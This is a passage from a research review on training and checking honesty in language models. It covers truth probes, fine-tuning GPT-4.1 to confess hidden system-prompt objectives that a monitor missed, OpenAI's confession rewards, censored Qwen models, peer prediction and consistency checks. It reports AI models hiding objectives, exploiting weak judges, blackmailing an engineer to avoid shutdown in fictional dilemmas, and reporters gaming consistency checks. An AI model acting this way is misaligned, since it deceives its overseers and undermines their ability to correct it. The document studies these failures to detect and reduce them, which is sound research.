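A probe that finds the truth shows that the model has the information, which Christiano and colleagues require before they count a wrong answer as dishonest. For simple facts in these models, the probe needs only a few thousand weights. This weakens, for such facts, the argument that an honest reporter must be complex to translate the model's concepts. But a probe for Alice's opinion is just as small. On this evidence, neither reporter is clearly simpler, and a method may pick up whichever feature is more prominent.

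A probe can recover the right answer from a model's activations while the model gives a wrong one, as happened when Mallen and colleagues' models gave Bob's answers. A direction that separates true from false also may not affect what the model says. When Ying and colleagues pushed the activations of Llama 3.1 8B along several of their directions, most of the topic-specific ones made the model slightly favour correct answers, while the general truth direction made it slightly worse.

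The stress tests also don't show what a fine-tuned reporter would do. Canavan and colleagues tested only techniques that leave the model's weights unchanged, and did not test fine-tuning or any of the weak-to-strong methods. Fine-tuning can strengthen a faint feature or build a new one, so the reporter may not end up using the feature that was most prominent beforehand. A developer could check by measuring how prominent truth and the evaluator's opinion are in several models, fine-tuning each model on questions where the two agree, and testing it on questions where they differ. If salience is the right explanation, each reporter should follow whichever feature was more prominent before fine-tuning.

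Without pressure to answer otherwise, capable models seem to report much of what guides their other answers. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers a model's belief about a case from many different responses, then tries to predict those responses from a single probability the model states. For the best models, the stated probability achieved over 90% of the full inference's predictive performance. It was considerably less predictive for weaker models. The method would miss any knowledge that never affects a model's responses, because it infers beliefs from what models say and choose.

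A probe can have the opposite weakness and follow the model's answer too closely. *Not One Belief* (2026) trained a truth probe on the first turn of conversations with Qwen2.5-7B and kept it fixed as the user replied. As the conversation went on, the probe's reading moved with the answer the model kept. A probe and a model may therefore agree because the model is honest, or because the probe is reading the answer the model has settled on.

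## Does honesty trained on checkable answers extend to what only the model knows about itself?

A user may want to know whether a model believes its own answer, whether it took shortcuts on a task, or whether it has an aim that it isn't disclosing. Outsiders often can't settle such questions, so the main evidence is the model's own report.

Researchers can still study such questions by setting the true answer themselves. If they instruct a model to pursue a secret objective, they know the true answer to "Do you have a secret objective?" is yes. They can then train the model to answer a different kind of checkable question truthfully and see whether it reveals the objective.

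### From admitting mistakes to admitting secrets

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, ran this experiment on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. Their training set has 385 high-school questions in 12 subjects. Each question appears in two short conversations, one in which the assistant answers correctly and one in which it answers wrongly. In both, the user then asks whether the last response was true, and the assistant replies honestly. For example, after calling cell death from injury "apoptosis" (the correct term is necrosis), the assistant says that it was not telling the truth.

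The researchers trained the model on the wrong answers as well as the admissions, so it learned both to make mistakes and to admit them. On 400 new questions, it gave false answers 39% of the time. When asked whether an answer was true, it was right 96% of the time.

They then gave the model four long tasks. In each, the system prompt (the developer's instructions) contained a hidden objective and an order to keep it confidential. A travel assistant booked flights for conference visitors while favouring American Airlines, whose flights cost far more. Another assistant planned a day trip while secretly sharing a user's location with an outside email address. In the other two tasks, a tutor taught the user while trying to obtain their email address or to pass on a suspicious link. A second copy of GPT-4.1 monitored the transcripts without seeing the system prompt, and in three of the four tasks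 it never detected the hidden objective.

Before fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 never admitted to a hidden objective when asked directly, but afterwards it nearly always did. Its F1 score, which combines the share of hidden objectives that it admitted with the share of its admissions that were true, rose from 0 to 0.98 out of 1. When it had no hidden objective, it claimed to have one at most 1% of the time. Scores were also high, between 0.81 and 0.89, for questions about its transparency or its compliance with guidelines. Two questions about harm scored only 0.32 and 0.55, partly because an objective such as booking expensive flights is undesirable without being obviously harmful.

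The interrogator also asked what the objective was. The fine-tuned model revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task, while the original revealed none. In a harder version, the system prompt gave the model an innocent objective to use as a cover story. This made no difference on three of the four tasks. But models differ in how much they hide without special training. Claude Sonnet 4 revealed up to 40% of the details without it.

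Fine-tuning changed only what the model said about its hidden objectives. The model still pursued them, and completed them about as often as before.

At least in the three tasks where the monitor noticed nothing, a reporter limited to what the interrogator could see would have denied having a hidden objective. The fine-tuned model was therefore using information that the interrogator lacked. This rules out the simplest evaluator simulator, but not one that predicts the judgement of someone who has also read the system prompt. That person would know about the hidden objective, so a reporter simulating them would also disclose it.

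Before any fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 could correctly say whether an answer was true 99% of the time, but it denied every hidden objective. Its honesty about factual mistakes had not extended to its secrets by itself. Training the model only on the admissions, with the wrong answers supplied as text, did not help much. Detection then fell sharply on two tasks, and the model revealed no details on any task.

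Li and colleagues suggest that the model has to learn to make the mistakes itself. When they trained it only to give wrong answers, its accuracy at judging its answers fell from 99% to 72%. Training on admissions may then change the model more, because there are misjudgments to correct.

### Labels that match the truth but not the belief

In the original training set, the model knew the answers, so an honest admission matched both the truth and its belief. Those labels would fit both a model that reports what it believes and one that predicts the answer key. To distinguish the two, Li and colleagues used questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by experts. They chose questions that GPT-4.1 got wrong in all ten attempts, giving the same wrong answer at least 70% of the time. They treated this repeated answer as the model's belief.

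They used these questions to build two training sets, which differ only in what the assistant says when the user asks whether its answer was true.

| The assistant's first answer | Is it true? | Does the model believe it? | Reply that matches the truth | Reply that matches the belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's usual wrong answer | No | Yes | "No, it was false" | "Yes, it was true" |
| The correct answer | Yes | No | "Yes, it was true" | "No, it was false" |

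After training on replies that matched the truth, the model mostly stopped revealing hidden objectives. Training on replies that matched its beliefs restored much, but not all, of the effect. Although these replies were all factually false, training on them made the model more honest than training on the correct ones did.

This result suggests that the original training taught GPT-4.1 to report its beliefs rather than to predict the answer key. If the model had confessed because it learned to predict the key, correct replies about hard questions should have worked as well, since they match the key. Instead, the effect depended on the model's beliefs. A general habit of confessing can't explain the difference, because both sets contain the same first answers and the same two kinds of reply.

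The result also means that more accurate labels don't always make a model more honest. If a model is wrong about a question, a correct label rewards it for saying something it doesn't believe. Li and colleagues found that reversing a random 10% of the replies in the original set weakened the effect. A developer whose model is confidently wrong about a tenth of the training questions might do similar damage by using correct labels throughout. It may be safer to leave such questions out when training a model to report on itself, but the developer would need a way to identify them, such as asking the model each question many times.

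### What else could explain it

The comparison is flawed because the model believes the wrong answer and disbelieves the correct one. Correct replies therefore contradict its beliefs, and it could learn to give them by misreporting what it believes. The result may therefore show that practice at lying suppresses confession, rather than that learning to predict an answer key fails to produce it. The model may instead have learned the correct answers as new facts, in which case the training changed what it knew and taught it little about reporting. Questions on which the model has no settled opinion could test both explanations, because the correct labels would not contradict its beliefs.

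A repeated answer is also imperfect evidence of belief, because a model may guess the same way every time. Training on replies that match belief teaches the model to endorse the answer it would usually give and to reject one it wouldn't. The model may therefore have carried over a readiness to say when a response departs from its usual behaviour, which would also help to expose a hidden objective.

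The fine-tuned model may have confessed partly because it had become less obedient. The system prompt had told it to keep the objective secret, and training a model to give false answers may make it less likely to follow such orders. Li and colleagues tested this with 247 cases in which a system prompt conflicted with a user's request, none of which involved deception. The model followed the system prompt 72% of the time before fine-tuning and 61% afterwards. They think this contributed to the confessions but was not the main cause. If it were, I'd expect a much larger fall in obedience, because the model went from never confessing to confessing nearly every time.

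 The comparison between truth and belief points the same way, because both of its training sets contain the same first answers.

Some of what the model learned was superficial. In several of the published transcripts, the interrogator asks whether the objective has other details, and the model answers that its last reply was accurate, which is a stock sentence from the training set.

The hardest limitation to overcome is that the hidden objective was written in the prompt, where the model could read it. Li and colleagues also had the fine-tuned model answer questions about transcripts that the original GPT-4.1 had produced. The F1 score on the main question fell only from 0.98 to 0.90, although the model gave fewer details and cover stories worked better. Since the model could report another model's hidden objectives almost as well as its own, it was not relying much on self-knowledge.

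Asking a model about an aim it acquired in training would be a harder test, because the model might pursue the aim without being able to describe it. Some models can describe habits learned in training. In an experiment by Betley and colleagues, cited by Li and colleagues, models fine-tuned to write insecure code could describe their code as insecure.

### A separate reward for confessing

Li and colleagues had a correct label for every admission, but OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that doesn't need such labels. After the model answers a user, it receives a system message with a request to report on that answer. The model lists the instructions it should have followed, states whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. A separate reward model scores the report, and this score never affects the reward for the answer,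 so the model loses no reward by admitting to a shortcut.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labelled its sentences with the required counts, although the first had 11 words. In its report, it admitted that it had not met the requirement.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on datasets designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the probability that the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess was 4.4%. If this is a share of all responses, as the wording suggests, the proportion of violations that the model failed to confess depends on how often it broke instructions. That proportion would be about 9% if it broke them in half of its responses, and 22% if it broke them in a fifth.

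Without correct labels, the reward for the report depends only on an evaluator's judgment. OpenAI still expects training to favor honesty, because it is generally easier for a model to give a truthful account, backed by evidence, than to invent a coherent story that satisfies the evaluator. This is the argument that honest reporting is simpler to learn, applied to a model's own conduct.

How well this training works should depend on what the judge can find out. Suppose the judge accepts an honest confession 90% of the time and catches a false denial 30% of the time. If an accepted report earns a reward of 1 and a rejected one earns 0, confessing earns 0.9 on average and denying earns 0.7. But if the misconduct leaves no trace the judge could find, denying earns 1, while confessing still earns 0.9, or less if the judge is less likely to accept confessions without evidence. Training therefore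 favors confession over denial only where the judge has a fair chance of catching a denial. In other cases, the method works only if the model keeps its habit of confessing even though denial earns more.

One of OpenAI's experiments shows that the judge doesn't have to be very good. The researchers used a weaker, easily fooled model to reward both the answers and the reports. As the model being trained learned to exploit this judge, its answers scored higher with it but lower with a stronger judge. Its reports still became more accurate, and it eventually confessed in nearly every case where it had failed to comply. The task was hard enough to make fooling the judge worthwhile, but describing what the model had done was easy. Bottman and Oblomkov's models likewise avoided bluffing when their honest attempts succeeded often enough. OpenAI's experiment doesn't cover misconduct that even the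 stronger judge would miss, because the researchers relied on that judge to measure honesty.

When the model failed to confess, it had usually misunderstood an instruction or not noticed a mistake, as one would expect of an honest reporter. Confessions also worked when the model wrote no reasoning before its answer, so they were not just summaries of visible reasoning. OpenAI used relatively little computation and data, and does not yet know whether confessions will stay honest with more training.

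### Models that developers trained to censor

Both experiments tested misconduct that the researchers had set out to provoke. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) instead studied models that Chinese developers had already trained to censor politically sensitive topics. Qwen3 models often give false answers about the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989 or the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, but they occasionally answer correctly, which suggests that they have the knowledge.

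The test consists of 90 questions on such topics and more than 1,500 facts that a good answer might mention. The researchers fine-tuned two Qwen3 models on conversations about unrelated subjects, in which the assistant says whether its previous response was honest and unbiased. They asked each test question ten times and pooled the answers. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking revealed 26% of the facts before fine-tuning and 73% afterwards. The training data contained nothing about the censored topics, so the model must already have known these facts.

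It is less clear that the model had learned honesty. Training on Alpaca, an ordinary set of instructions and replies not designed to teach honesty, also produced high honesty scores. When Casademunt and colleagues kept the instructions but replaced the replies with ones from DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model, the benefit disappeared, so further training alone can't explain the improvement. The original replies, which came from a Western model, may have moved the Qwen models away from the values behind the censorship.

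Honesty data generated by the Qwen models usually worked better than data generated by Claude, so Western influence doesn't explain all of the gain. The best honesty data also worked better than Alpaca. But some of the gain probably came from weaker censorship, since filling the prompt with unrelated conversations also made the models more forthcoming.

Casademunt and colleagues also asked the original models to judge whether their own answers were false. When the prompt presented an answer as another model's work, both models were nearly as accurate as GPT-4.1 mini, an uncensored model. When asked instead whether its own last response contained errors, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking reported errors more often after truthful responses than after untruthful ones. Qwen3-32B did better, but it tended to report errors it had not made. A model may therefore be able to recognise a falsehood but be unable,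 or unwilling, to acknowledge it as its own.

### How far trained character spreads

Anthropic has studied the broader question of whether training a model to behave well in some situations makes it behave well in others. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested older Claude models on fictional dilemmas, such as one in which an AI could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after different kinds of fine-tuning, averaged over three dilemmas.

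| Fine-tuning data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI behaves well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more reasoning about its values | About 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | About 1% |
| An AI advises people who face dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice data is the least like the test, because the person faces the dilemma and the AI only discusses it. It matched the best of the other datasets with about 1/28 as much text, and gave the best overall result on a separate automated audit. Training on dilemmas similar to those in the test lowered the score on the test but did not reduce misbehaviour on held-out audits. In another experiment, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

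Kutasov and colleagues measured how models behave, not whether they report their beliefs. If honesty follows the same pattern, how honestly a model answers questions like those in its training set is a poor guide to how honestly it will answer others. Training on examples that explain why honesty matters might also improve honesty on a wider range of questions than training on admissions alone. *Spilling the Beans* provides tentative evidence for this. The model revealed less about its hidden objectives when every training conversation included an instruction to admit factual errors, perhaps because it learned only to follow that instruction. Adding a description of an assistant that values honesty above everything else made the model reveal more on two of the four tasks.

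What a model learns from its training examples also depends on its earlier training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents about how they should behave, then fine-tuned them. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on the documents. A developer can therefore influence which of several rules a model learns from the same examples, even without labels for the cases where those rules give different answers.

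Broad transfer is possible, but a developer shouldn't expect it by default. Lindsey (2026), describing Anthropic's later experience in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier results, since Kutasov and colleagues tried many datasets and found that most of the obvious ones worked badly.

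Lindsey also notes that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so outsiders have less evidence for checking a model's self-reports. Researchers are trying to read the model's activations instead. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues translated activations into text in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), and found cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 believed that it was being evaluated but did not say so. Where such readings are reliable, developers can use them to answer questions about the model, and could use the answers as training labels.

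### Asking about experience

In *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports* (2023), Ethan Perez and Robert Long proposed a similar approach to the harder question of whether an AI system has conscious experiences or other states that would matter morally. They suggest training a model on many questions about itself whose answers researchers know, while limiting any incentives that would bias its reports. They hope the model will develop something like introspection, and that this will carry over to questions about experience.

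Models can learn some checkable facts about themselves. In *Looking Inward*, Binder and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. A model predicted itself better than a second model did, even though the second had trained on examples of the first one's behaviour. A model that relied only on outside evidence should not have had this advantage. The researchers found the advantage on simple tasks but not on more complex ones.

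Nobody can run a comparison like this for experience, because there is no record of a model's experiences to score its answers against. Training can also bias those answers. Language models learn from the writing of people who describe their feelings, which makes them more likely to claim feelings of their own, and developers can train a model to deny having any. An evaluator simulator would give whichever answer about experience its evaluators expected, and it could still answer every checkable question about itself correctly.

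Even an honest answer might be false. The experiment that set belief against truth used exam questions that GPT-4.1 consistently got wrong, and the more successful training rewarded the model for standing by its false beliefs. At best, such training would lead a model to say what it believes about its own experience, and it might have picked up that belief from human writing rather than from any insight into its own states. Perez and Long suggest checking whether a model's reports stay the same across contexts and agree with those of similar models, but models that learned from the same text could share the same mistake.

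## Can consistency or agreement stand in for a missing outcome?

Nobody can look up what a model experiences, or what would have happened under a policy that no government adopted. To score answers to such questions, a developer has to compare them with something other than the outcome. Researchers have proposed occasional expensive checks, other reporters' answers, or the reporter's own answers to related questions. None of these is much use if an evaluator simulator can score as well as an honest reporter.

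### Checking a few answers at random

Some questions go unresolved only because checking them is expensive. A developer might need a week of an expert's time to find out whether a program hides a flaw, and so can afford to check only one program in a hundred. If the developer chooses programs at random with probability r, the expected penalty for a dishonest report shrinks in proportion to r. Dividing each score by r restores it:

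r × (1/r)[(p − q)² + q(1 − q)] = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Reporting a probability of 1 while believing 0.7 again adds 0.09 to a forecaster's expected penalty, instead of 0.0009. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) gives the example of forecasting whether ten studies will replicate. Honest forecasts can still earn the highest reward when researchers may repeat only one of them.

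Checking only a fraction of the questions makes the scores much noisier. For a forecaster who believes and reports a probability of 0.7, checking one question in a hundred multiplies the variance of the score by about 230. To measure the forecaster's average score as precisely as before, the developer needs about 230 times as many questions, but only about 2.3 times as many checks.

The developer can also check suspicious answers more often, dividing each score by that answer's chance of being checked. But this chance must not depend on the outcome. Lehmann describes a manager who asks an adviser for the probability that the firm will go bankrupt next quarter, and promises to pay for accuracy when the quarter ends. The firm can't pay if it goes bankrupt, so the adviser does best by reporting zero. Dividing the score can't fix this, because the answer has no chance of being scored if the firm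 fails.

Random checks by experts work well against a reporter that imitates the ordinary evaluator, because that reporter loses points whenever an expert finds a flaw that the evaluator would have missed and an honest reporter would have mentioned. A reporter that predicts the expert's verdict would pass these checks, but if the experts are always right, it gives the same answers as an honest reporter on every question they could check.

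For questions that no expert could settle, r is zero and there is nothing to rescale. The developer could mix these questions with ones that experts could settle, and a model that couldn't tell which might be checked would still do best by answering them all honestly. But a capable model can usually recognise a question about what would have happened under another policy. How it answers then depends on how its training generalises, as before.

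### Paying a reporter for information about another

If nobody can check an answer, a developer can compare it with someone else's. In 2004, von Ahn and Dabbish created a computer game in which two players label the same image and score points when their labels match. Lehmann illustrates a weakness of this approach with a picture of an Iberian lynx. A player who recognises the species should still type just "lynx", because the other player probably won't recognise it. The game rewards players for guessing what others will say, and an evaluator simulator works by making the same kind of guess.

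Peer prediction, which Miller and colleagues proposed in 2005, instead rewards a report for the information it gives about another report. One version pays reporter A

log P(B's report | A's report) − log P(B's report),

so A earns more if its report makes B's easier to predict.

Suppose two reporters, A and B, must say whether the diamond is in the vault, which it is half the time. Each has evidence that is right 90% of the time, with independent errors. If both report what their evidence suggests, they agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Each scores ln(0.82/0.5) = 0.49 when they agree and ln(0.18/0.5) = −1.02 when they don't, for an average of 0.22. If B stays honest and A reverses its answers, A's average falls to −0.75. If A always answers "yes", it falls to −0.26. Neither reporter can gain by changing its strategy alone, so honesty is an equilibrium.

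But there are other equilibria. Suppose both reporters also see the camera's video, which is right only 80% of the time, and both report what the video appears to show. They then always agree. The table gives each reporter's average payment under two designs. In one, the designer calculates the probabilities in advance, assuming both reporters are honest. In the other, the designer estimates them from how the reporters actually behave.

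| What both reporters do | Probabilities that assume honesty | Probabilities estimated from behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Report their own evidence | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Report the opposite of their evidence | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Always say "yes" | 0.49 | 0 |
| Report what the video appears to show | 0.49 | 0.69 |

The second design removes the reward for always saying "yes", since a report that never changes carries no information. But it rewards the reporters most for reporting what the video shows, which is what an evaluator simulator would do. If a thief leaves a convincing fake, a reporter that detects the theft gets less reward for reporting it, because the other reporter will say that the diamond is there.

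Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) asks each respondent for their own answer and a forecast of how everyone else will answer. The designer doesn't need to know any probabilities in advance. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted. For example, if 40% of reviewers recommend publishing a paper and the typical forecast was 25%, a recommendation to publish scores ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47. People who hold an opinion tend to take it as evidence that others hold it too, so they expect it to be more common than other people predict. This makes honesty an equilibrium, but Lehmann notes that the method needs many respondents and that dishonest equilibria can give them scores at least as high.

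### Markets that settle on a later forecast

Srinivasan and colleagues use a better-informed reporter as the reference. In their market, traders arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts, and state a probability. After each forecast the market closes with some small probability. The last few traders get a flat fee. Everyone else is paid for how far they moved the forecast towards the final one. If r is the final trader's probability of yes, a trader who changes the forecast from q₀ to q₁ earns

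r log(q₁/q₀) + (1 − r) log((1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)).

Suppose a trader raises the forecast from 0.5 to 0.7. They earn 0.25 if the final forecast is 0.9 and lose 0.34 if it is 0.2.

A trader might exaggerate to influence the final forecast. To prevent this, enough traders, each with fresh evidence, must report between that trader and the final forecast to make the effect of one false report negligible. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is then an equilibrium. If every trader repeats the same forecast, nobody improves on the previous one, so nobody earns anything. The market also has an equilibrium in which everyone swaps the meanings of yes and no.

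The proof assumes that traders start from the same beliefs and that their evidence is independent once the truth is fixed. The second assumption is hard to satisfy with language models, because they learn from much the same text and often make the same mistakes. If a hundred traders all rely on the same video, together they have no more evidence about a hidden theft than one trader has.

Experiments with people have given mixed results. Lehmann reviews more than 25 mechanisms and finds the evidence sparse and weak. In a 2014 experiment, online workers who repeatedly played a simple peer-prediction game soon coordinated on dishonest reports that paid better. Workers on a flat fee were more honest, though honesty took no effort in this game. Reciprocal scoring, which paid people more the better they predicted expert forecasters' answers, did better in a trial that randomly assigned 1,284 people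 to three payment schemes. Their forecasts were about as accurate as those of people scored against real outcomes. But they may have assumed that the experts were close to the truth, which would make predicting the experts nearly the same task as predicting the outcome.

In many tests of Bayesian truth serum, experimenters told people that honest answers would earn the most but didn't explain how the method works. In one study, people who answered a hypothetical question said they would donate 77% of their earnings, while people whose donations were real gave 44%. Another group, told that honest answers would earn the most, answered the hypothetical question with 47%. This result supports telling people that honesty pays, but it provides little evidence about the payment rule itself.

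### Peer prediction with language models

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applied peer prediction to language models. Several models answer the same question, and a separate model, called the expert, estimates how likely one model's answer is before and after reading another's. The model whose answer the expert read is scored by the increase in log probability. The expert doesn't have to know the right answer.

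In the training experiment, the participants were four copies of Llama 3.1 8B, one of them instructed to deceive, and the expert had only 135 million parameters. The 37,079 questions covered 85 domains, from mathematics to law. The researchers first fine-tuned a model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the answer in each pair with the higher peer-prediction score. This recovered most of the lost accuracy without correct labels, and worked better than having a 7-billion-parameter model judge the answers directly.

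Peer prediction also distinguished honest from deceptive answers when the expert was much weaker than the participants, even when the deceptive models were more than 100 times its size. Direct judging did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size. Qiu and colleagues compare the expert to a juror listening to an informant. A juror who can't work out the answer relies more on the informant, so the informant's honesty makes a bigger difference.

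A stronger expert could make the scores worse. The table shows how well three kinds of score correlated with whether individual answers were correct, for participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Parameters in the expert or judge | Peer prediction | A consistency-based score | Direct judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | 0.08 | −0.02 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
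| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.15 | 0.24 |

These correlations are low partly because they compare a continuous score with a right-or-wrong result. Averaged by subject, peer-prediction scores had a correlation of 0.50 with accuracy. The correlation was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, close to zero in the humanities, and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suggest choosing the expert by testing candidates on questions with known answers. That is sensible, but a developer would then have to assume that an expert that works on those questions also works on questions nobody can check.

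Scores also depend on the composition of the group. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive participants outscored honest ones once they made up at least half of a group of four. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest participants usually still scored higher. The method also worked with equal numbers of honest and deceptive models from different families, so it doesn't depend only on resemblance to an honest majority.

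None of these experiments tested a group in which every participant reports what an evaluator would believe. A theorem in the paper shows that no equilibrium gives a higher reward than honest reporting, but it assumes that participants can report only information from their own answers. Models that can also predict what the evaluator would believe can coordinate on that prediction instead. In the two-reporter example, this gave about three times the reward of honest reporting, because both reporters could see the same video. A weak expert might make the problem worse, since it has the most to learn from a mistake that all the participants share. Qiu and colleagues leave collusion as an open problem.

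### Answers that clash across scenes

A developer with only one reporter can still compare its answers with each other. In their 2021 report, Christiano and colleagues considered penalising a reporter whose answers to different inputs are inconsistent. For example, tampering might occur in two scenes with nearly identical actions and footage but be visible in only one. A reporter that mentions the tampering only where it is visible may be reporting what a person could see instead of what happened.

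Other inconsistencies show up only across many scenes. Suppose the vault sometimes reads one location in the camera's memory over and over, which can corrupt the picture. When it does this, the predictor gives a 49% chance that the camera will be tampered with and a 1% chance that the vault will stop the robber. A person who notices the repeated reads doesn't understand why they matter, and gives each event a 1% chance.

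The diamond looks safe in about half of these scenes. A person who sees it there considers tampering and a successful defence equally likely explanations. A simulator of this person therefore reports tampering in about 25% of the scenes and a successful defence in about 25%, but almost never both, because either one is enough to explain the picture. An honest reporter reports tampering in 49% and a successful defence in 1%, and treats the two events as unrelated. People can notice that the diamond looks safe far more often than they expected, even if they don't know why. They could then penalise a reporter that is less likely to report one event when it reports the other.

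The counterexample is a reporter that learns to look consistent. It starts with the answers a person would give, searches for suspicious patterns, and changes enough answers to hide them. To do this, it must detect where the person's expectations are wrong. Running the full predictor many times to detect these errors could take more computation than answering honestly. But if the predictor is a trillion times the size of the person's model of the world, the reporter could run an intermediate model, only twice the size of the person's, many times with little computation.

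It is unclear how well this would work. An intermediate model that detects the memory trick might miss a stranger one, and the reporter would then fail consistency checks on scenes involving that trick. But it could still have a lower total loss than the honest reporter if it fails only a few checks and uses much less computation. The honest reporter may also fail some checks, since people are wrong about how some events are related. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some way of cheating always exists, because otherwise consistency checks could establish the truth by themselves. They call their argument far from watertight, and think it quite possible that some check would make honesty take much less computation.

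### What consistency guarantees

A developer can use consistency to improve probability forecasts without knowing the outcome. Suppose a language model gives a 0.6 probability that a law will pass and, asked separately, a 0.6 probability that it won't. Whether or not the law passes, the Brier losses on the two forecasts add up to 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. Changing both forecasts to 0.5 reduces the total to 0.50 in either case, so the developer can be sure that the second pair is better even if nobody ever learns whether the law passed.

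Developers can run many checks like this on a language-model forecaster. An event can't be more probable than a broader event that includes it, and the probabilities of mutually exclusive events can't add up to more than one. These checks would catch real faults, such as the high confidence that Damani and colleagues' model sometimes gave to incompatible answers.

But the guaranteed gain in the example was only 0.02. A forecaster who gives 0.9 to the law passing and 0.1 to it failing is consistent, and so is one who gives 0.1 and 0.9. If the law passes, their total losses are 0.02 and 1.62, but we can't use consistency to decide which of them to believe. An evaluator simulator could pass these checks by removing the contradictions in the evaluator's beliefs without making any of those beliefs more accurate.

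### Searching for a coherent set of labels

Consistency can also serve as a way to produce labels. Contrast-consistent search used it to train a probe. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, search for labels directly with a method called internal coherence maximization. It gives a set of labels the score

U = α × (the sum over all labels of log P(this label | all the other labelled examples)) − (the number of contradictions),

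where the probabilities come from a pretrained model and α sets the balance between the two terms. The first term is high if the labels seem to follow a single rule that the model can pick up from examples. Giving every claim the same label would also make it high, so the second term penalises contradictions, such as calling two different answers to one problem correct.

There are far too many possible sets of labels to try them all. The search typically starts with eight random labels and adds or revises one at a time, resolving any contradictions this creates. It keeps every change that raises the score and occasionally one that lowers it, so it doesn't get stuck too early.

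Wen and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3 models. It matched training on correct labels in tests of common misconceptions and school mathematics, and it beat training on ordinary annotators' labels at choosing the more helpful and harmless reply. The results seemed too good to the researchers. To check them, they deleted the correct labels from the data files and reran the method, and one of them reproduced the findings with separate code on another model.

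They also gave the model pairs of blog posts and asked which one a man had written. People were right 60% of the time, while the method reached 80%, the same as training on correct labels, so the method's labels were not limited by what people could tell. This is encouraging, but pretraining text contains many posts by people who mention their gender, so the model could have learned the pattern from posts where the answer was known.

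In a larger test, the researchers used the method to label 5,000 pairs of replies and trained a reward model for an assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4. On average, the assistant scored about the same as one trained with human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding. But the scores came from another reward model, so they don't measure how many answers were true.

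The method failed when the researchers invented a preference for poems that mention the sun. The model had no reason to connect the sun with a poem's quality, so the intended rule was too obscure to find, and the labels were no better than chance. The method could also fail if another rule is easier to predict than the truth. Suppose a model can predict each of 100 labels with probability 0.90 if the labels are true, and with probability 0.99 if they match a well-known expert's opinion. The sums of log probabilities are then −10.5 and −1.0, so if the expert never contradicts himself, the search selects labels that match his opinions over true ones. Canavan and colleagues found that other methods that don't use labels for the task similarly favor prominent features.

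*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of when such methods should work. It defines coherence as the joint probability that a pretrained model assigns to a whole set of behaviours. Its main theorem states that self-improvement succeeds when the pretrained model approximates the process that generates the data well. This condition plausibly holds for school mathematics, because most published solutions are correct. When nobody knows the answer to a question, a mistake that is common in the training text may be the most coherent answer.

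### Linking an unanswerable question to an answerable one

A set of answers can agree with each other and still be false. Suppose a thief replaces the diamond with a convincing fake. A reporter can say that the diamond is on the pedestal, that nobody entered the room and that the camera is working. These answers support each other and match everything people can see. People can detect the mistake only if at least one answer conflicts with something they can check.

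Lehmann describes a payment scheme, choice-matching, that tries to link answers that can't yet be checked to forecasts that soon can be. For example, respondents might predict what share of the world's energy will come from fusion in 2100 and whether a company will reach a fusion milestone by 2030. They earn points for their own 2030 forecasts and for the average 2030 score of everyone who gave the same answer about 2100. Someone sceptical about fusion should want to give the same 2100 answer as other sceptics, because they expect that group's 2030 forecasts to be the most accurate.

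This works only if people's beliefs about the two questions are correlated. A study in Warsaw paired the amount people would pay for solar panels with the amount they would give to reforestation. Only 54% of survey respondents thought the two amounts would rise together, and 25% thought one would rise as the other fell. The method therefore depends heavily on the choice of the second question.

Logic can link a checkable answer to an uncheckable one more firmly than correlation can. A program that crashes on some input has a bug, so the probability of a bug must be at least as high as the probability of that crash. Suppose a reporter believes the crash has a probability of 0.3, and the developer can run the program on that input and score the forecast. The reporter does best by answering 0.3. If it then reports a 0.05 chance of a bug, because an evaluator reading the code would see nothing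 wrong, its two answers contradict each other.

The reporter could still say 0.3 when it believes the chance of a bug is 0.6. The developer can raise the lower limit on its answer by asking about more inputs, up to the probability that the program fails on at least one of them. If the remaining bugs appear only in conditions that nobody can test, the reporter can leave them out without lowering its score or contradicting itself.

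## Does it help to tell the model where each claim or label came from?

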